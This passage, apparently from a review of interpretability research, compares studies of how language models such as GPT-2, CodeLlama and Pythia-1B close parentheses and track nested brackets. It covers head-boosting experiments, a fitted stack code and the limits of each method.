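Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025), in *Failure by Interference*, studied seven ordinary language models with between 124 million and 7 billion parameters. Each prompt is an instruction to print a number, followed by an unfinished Python expression such as "print(str(str(819". The model has to close the expression by choosing one of four tokens, which consist of one, two, three and four closing parentheses.

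Rai and colleagues took the vector that each attention head, and many individual neurons, added to the residual stream and converted it into scores for the four tokens. A component passed a prompt if its score for the correct token was at least as high as its scores for the other three. They called a component's mechanism sound if it was at least 70% accurate for more than one number of parentheses.

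Few components met this standard. Of the 1,024 attention heads in CodeLlama-7b, a model trained on code, 27 were accurate for one of the four numbers of parentheses, six for two, and one for all four. That last head was right almost 100% of the time, while the full model averaged 96%. The head attended mainly to the first function name whose parenthesis was still open.

Neurons are more limited, because each one always writes the same vector, multiplied by a positive or negative number. One CodeLlama neuron promotes ")" when this number is negative and the three- and four-parenthesis tokens when it is positive. It can therefore help when the correct token has one or four parentheses, but in the four-parenthesis case it also promotes the incorrect three-parenthesis token.

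Rai and colleagues concluded that these models can contain a good mechanism and still give the wrong answer, because less reliable components outweigh it. To test this, they multiplied the outputs of the most reliable heads by a factor between 1.1 and 2. All the models were already at or near 100% for one and two parentheses and stayed there. The table shows the accuracies for three and four, before and after boosting up to 60 heads:

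| Model | Three, before | Three, after | Four, before | Four, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 49% | about 100% | 0% | no large gain |
| GPT-2 Medium | 93% | about 100% | 0% | about 100% |
| GPT-2 Large | 88% | about 100% | 0% | about 100% |
| GPT-2 XL | 0% | about 100% | 0% | about 100% |
| Llama2-7b | 100% | about 100% | 1% | about 100% |
| CodeLlama-7b | 98% | about 100% | 87% | about 100% |
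| Pythia-6.9b | 100% | about 100% | 83% | about 100% |

In GPT-2 XL, boosting five heads raised accuracy at closing three parentheses from 0% to 100%. The models still closed one and two parentheses correctly, so the boost did not simply make longer tokens more likely. On HumanEval, a general test of code writing, boosting 20 heads had little effect on the scores of CodeLlama (30.5% to 29.9%) and Pythia (10.4% to 11.0%), but raised Llama2's from 11.6% to 17.1%.

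The jump from 0% to 100% may reflect a fairly small change inside the model. For a given number of parentheses, the prompts differ only in a three-digit number. If the correct token is consistently a close second, a slight boost to it will correct the model's predictions on nearly every prompt at once. Rai and colleagues note that their synthetic prompts may exaggerate the benefit. The mechanism is also uncertain, because on these prompts a head could get the answer by counting the word "str" without tracking parentheses.

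The experiment supports the claim that the heads carry useful information. It is less direct evidence that the unreliable components cause the errors, and removing those components would be a better test of that. The "vote" is not fully independent, since later components take the output of earlier ones as input. In GPT-2 Medium, boosting ten reliable heads gave almost perfect accuracy, but also boosting five heads that help with earlier steps reduced accuracy to 4%.

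### A stack code in Pythia-1B

Ji and colleagues used a task that, unlike these two, requires a model to remember the order of different brackets. They gave Pythia-1B strings from Dyck-(4,16) with the heading "Brackets:". The model had been trained on a large collection of text that includes source code, and the researchers did not train it further on brackets. They scored its predictions wherever the next symbol was a closing bracket.

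The model's accuracy of about 60% understates how well it matches brackets. In 77% of its errors it predicted an opening bracket, which was usually also legal. Among the four closing brackets alone, it ranked the right one first 86% of the time.

They first removed each of the model's 144 attention heads and feed-forward layers in turn, then used attention patterns, probes and further interventions to assign roles to 26 of them. In this account, components in layers 1 to 5 update the stack, and later ones read the required bracket type and turn it into a closing bracket.

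To find the stack directions, they fitted the activations with a sum:

activation ≈ b + the sum, over open brackets i, of (o_i + e_{i, type of bracket i})

Here b is a constant, o_i marks slot i as occupied, and e records the bracket's type. Slot 1 holds the bottom of the stack. For "([", the sum contains a round bracket in slot 1 and a square one in slot 2. For "[(", the two are swapped, so the encoding can preserve order. Each slot needs one direction for being occupied and three to distinguish four types, so six slots need 24 directions.

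Ji and colleagues fitted the directions on 256 strings and tested them on 384 new ones. When they removed the directions from the outputs of five feed-forward layers and three attention heads in layers 1 to 5, accuracy fell from 61.4% to 14.8%. Removing the same number of random directions left accuracy between 58.4% and 62.6%.

Accuracy fell, and the gap between the scores of the correct closing bracket and a randomly chosen wrong one shrank to 37% of its original size. The model had therefore lost information about bracket type, since a new preference for opening brackets could explain the fall in accuracy but not the smaller gap.

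Random directions are a weak comparison here, as in Singh's ablations, because 24 of them contain on average only 1.2% of the variance, while the fitted stack code accounts for 8.1% in layer 5. A fairer control would remove other directions with as much variance as the stack code.

The researchers also tested components separately. Removing the stack directions from one feed-forward layer at a time lowered accuracy by 2.5 percentage points in layer 1 and 18.7 in layer 3, but raised it by 0.4 in layer 2. Later in the network, they removed the directions that distinguish the four closing brackets. This lowered accuracy by 8.4 points when done to the feed-forward layer in layer 11, and by 8.2 points when done to one head in layer 14. Removing the same directions from each of the last three feed-forward layers raised accuracy by 2.5 to 2.8 points, so these layers were pushing the output away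 from the correct answer.

The model's memory of the stack is far from exact. Ji and colleagues trained probes on layer 5 to read the type in each of the first four slots, where guessing among four equally common types would give 25%:

| Slot | Original model | Stack directions removed | Random directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79.4% | 45.2% | 79.2% |
| 2 | 60.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| 3 | 56.9% | 37.1% | 56.0% |
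| 4 | 50.0% | 20.5% | 49.0% |

The slots also overlap, unlike those in the LSTM construction that gives every slot its own units. For a separate set of strings nested up to 15 deep, completely separate slots would need 60 directions, but ten were enough to capture 95% of the fitted code's squared size in layer 10. Because the experiment removed all 24 directions together, it doesn't show whether the model can use or change one slot independently of the others.

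The later lookup is also imprecise. The head in layer 14 attended most to the matching opening bracket in only 17.6% of cases, so its attention is far less focused than that of the small transformers Sharma and colleagues trained on brackets.

The stack directions also matter in more natural text, though apparently less. Removing these directions reduced accuracy from 83.6% to 58.2% on 177 closing brackets in natural contexts. The model presumably has other clues there, such as the surrounding words.

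### An average, a vote and a stack

These results conflict less than their descriptions suggest. The Python list and parenthesis tasks require only a count, so encoding a stack would give a model no advantage. Dyck-(4,16) requires the order of the brackets, which a single average of opening brackets cannot provide.

A network can also produce a stack code by averaging, as Wen and colleagues' uniform-attention network does. Ji and colleagues' formula would fit that network too. The formula describes what the activations contain but not how the model computes them.

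All three studies found some redundancy or opposition between components. The Python model has a second averaging head. The last feed-forward layers of Pythia-1B push against the right answer, as the unreliable components do in Rai and colleagues' account. In Pythia-6.9b, boosting either of two non-overlapping sets of four heads could raise accuracy on four parentheses to about 100%.

The studies disagree mainly about how widely a model spreads the computation. Gao and colleagues describe one short path, while the other two studies describe contributions from many components. Sparse training may explain part of this difference, because it discourages a model from spreading one variable over many channels. The methods also contribute. Pruning favors the smallest set of nodes that can do the task, so it tends to discard duplicates. Scoring components one at a time makes the computation look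 like a vote among them, and fitting a formula that assumes slots can only produce a code with slots.

Applying the methods to the same model would help separate these explanations. Researchers could insert increasing amounts of ordinary text between the brackets in Pythia-1B's input and measure the stack code. If the model builds the code by averaging over the whole context, the code should fade as the text gets longer, as the depth signal did in the Python model. They could also swap the type in a single slot, as in the test for slot-based LSTMs, to see whether the model uses the code as a stack.
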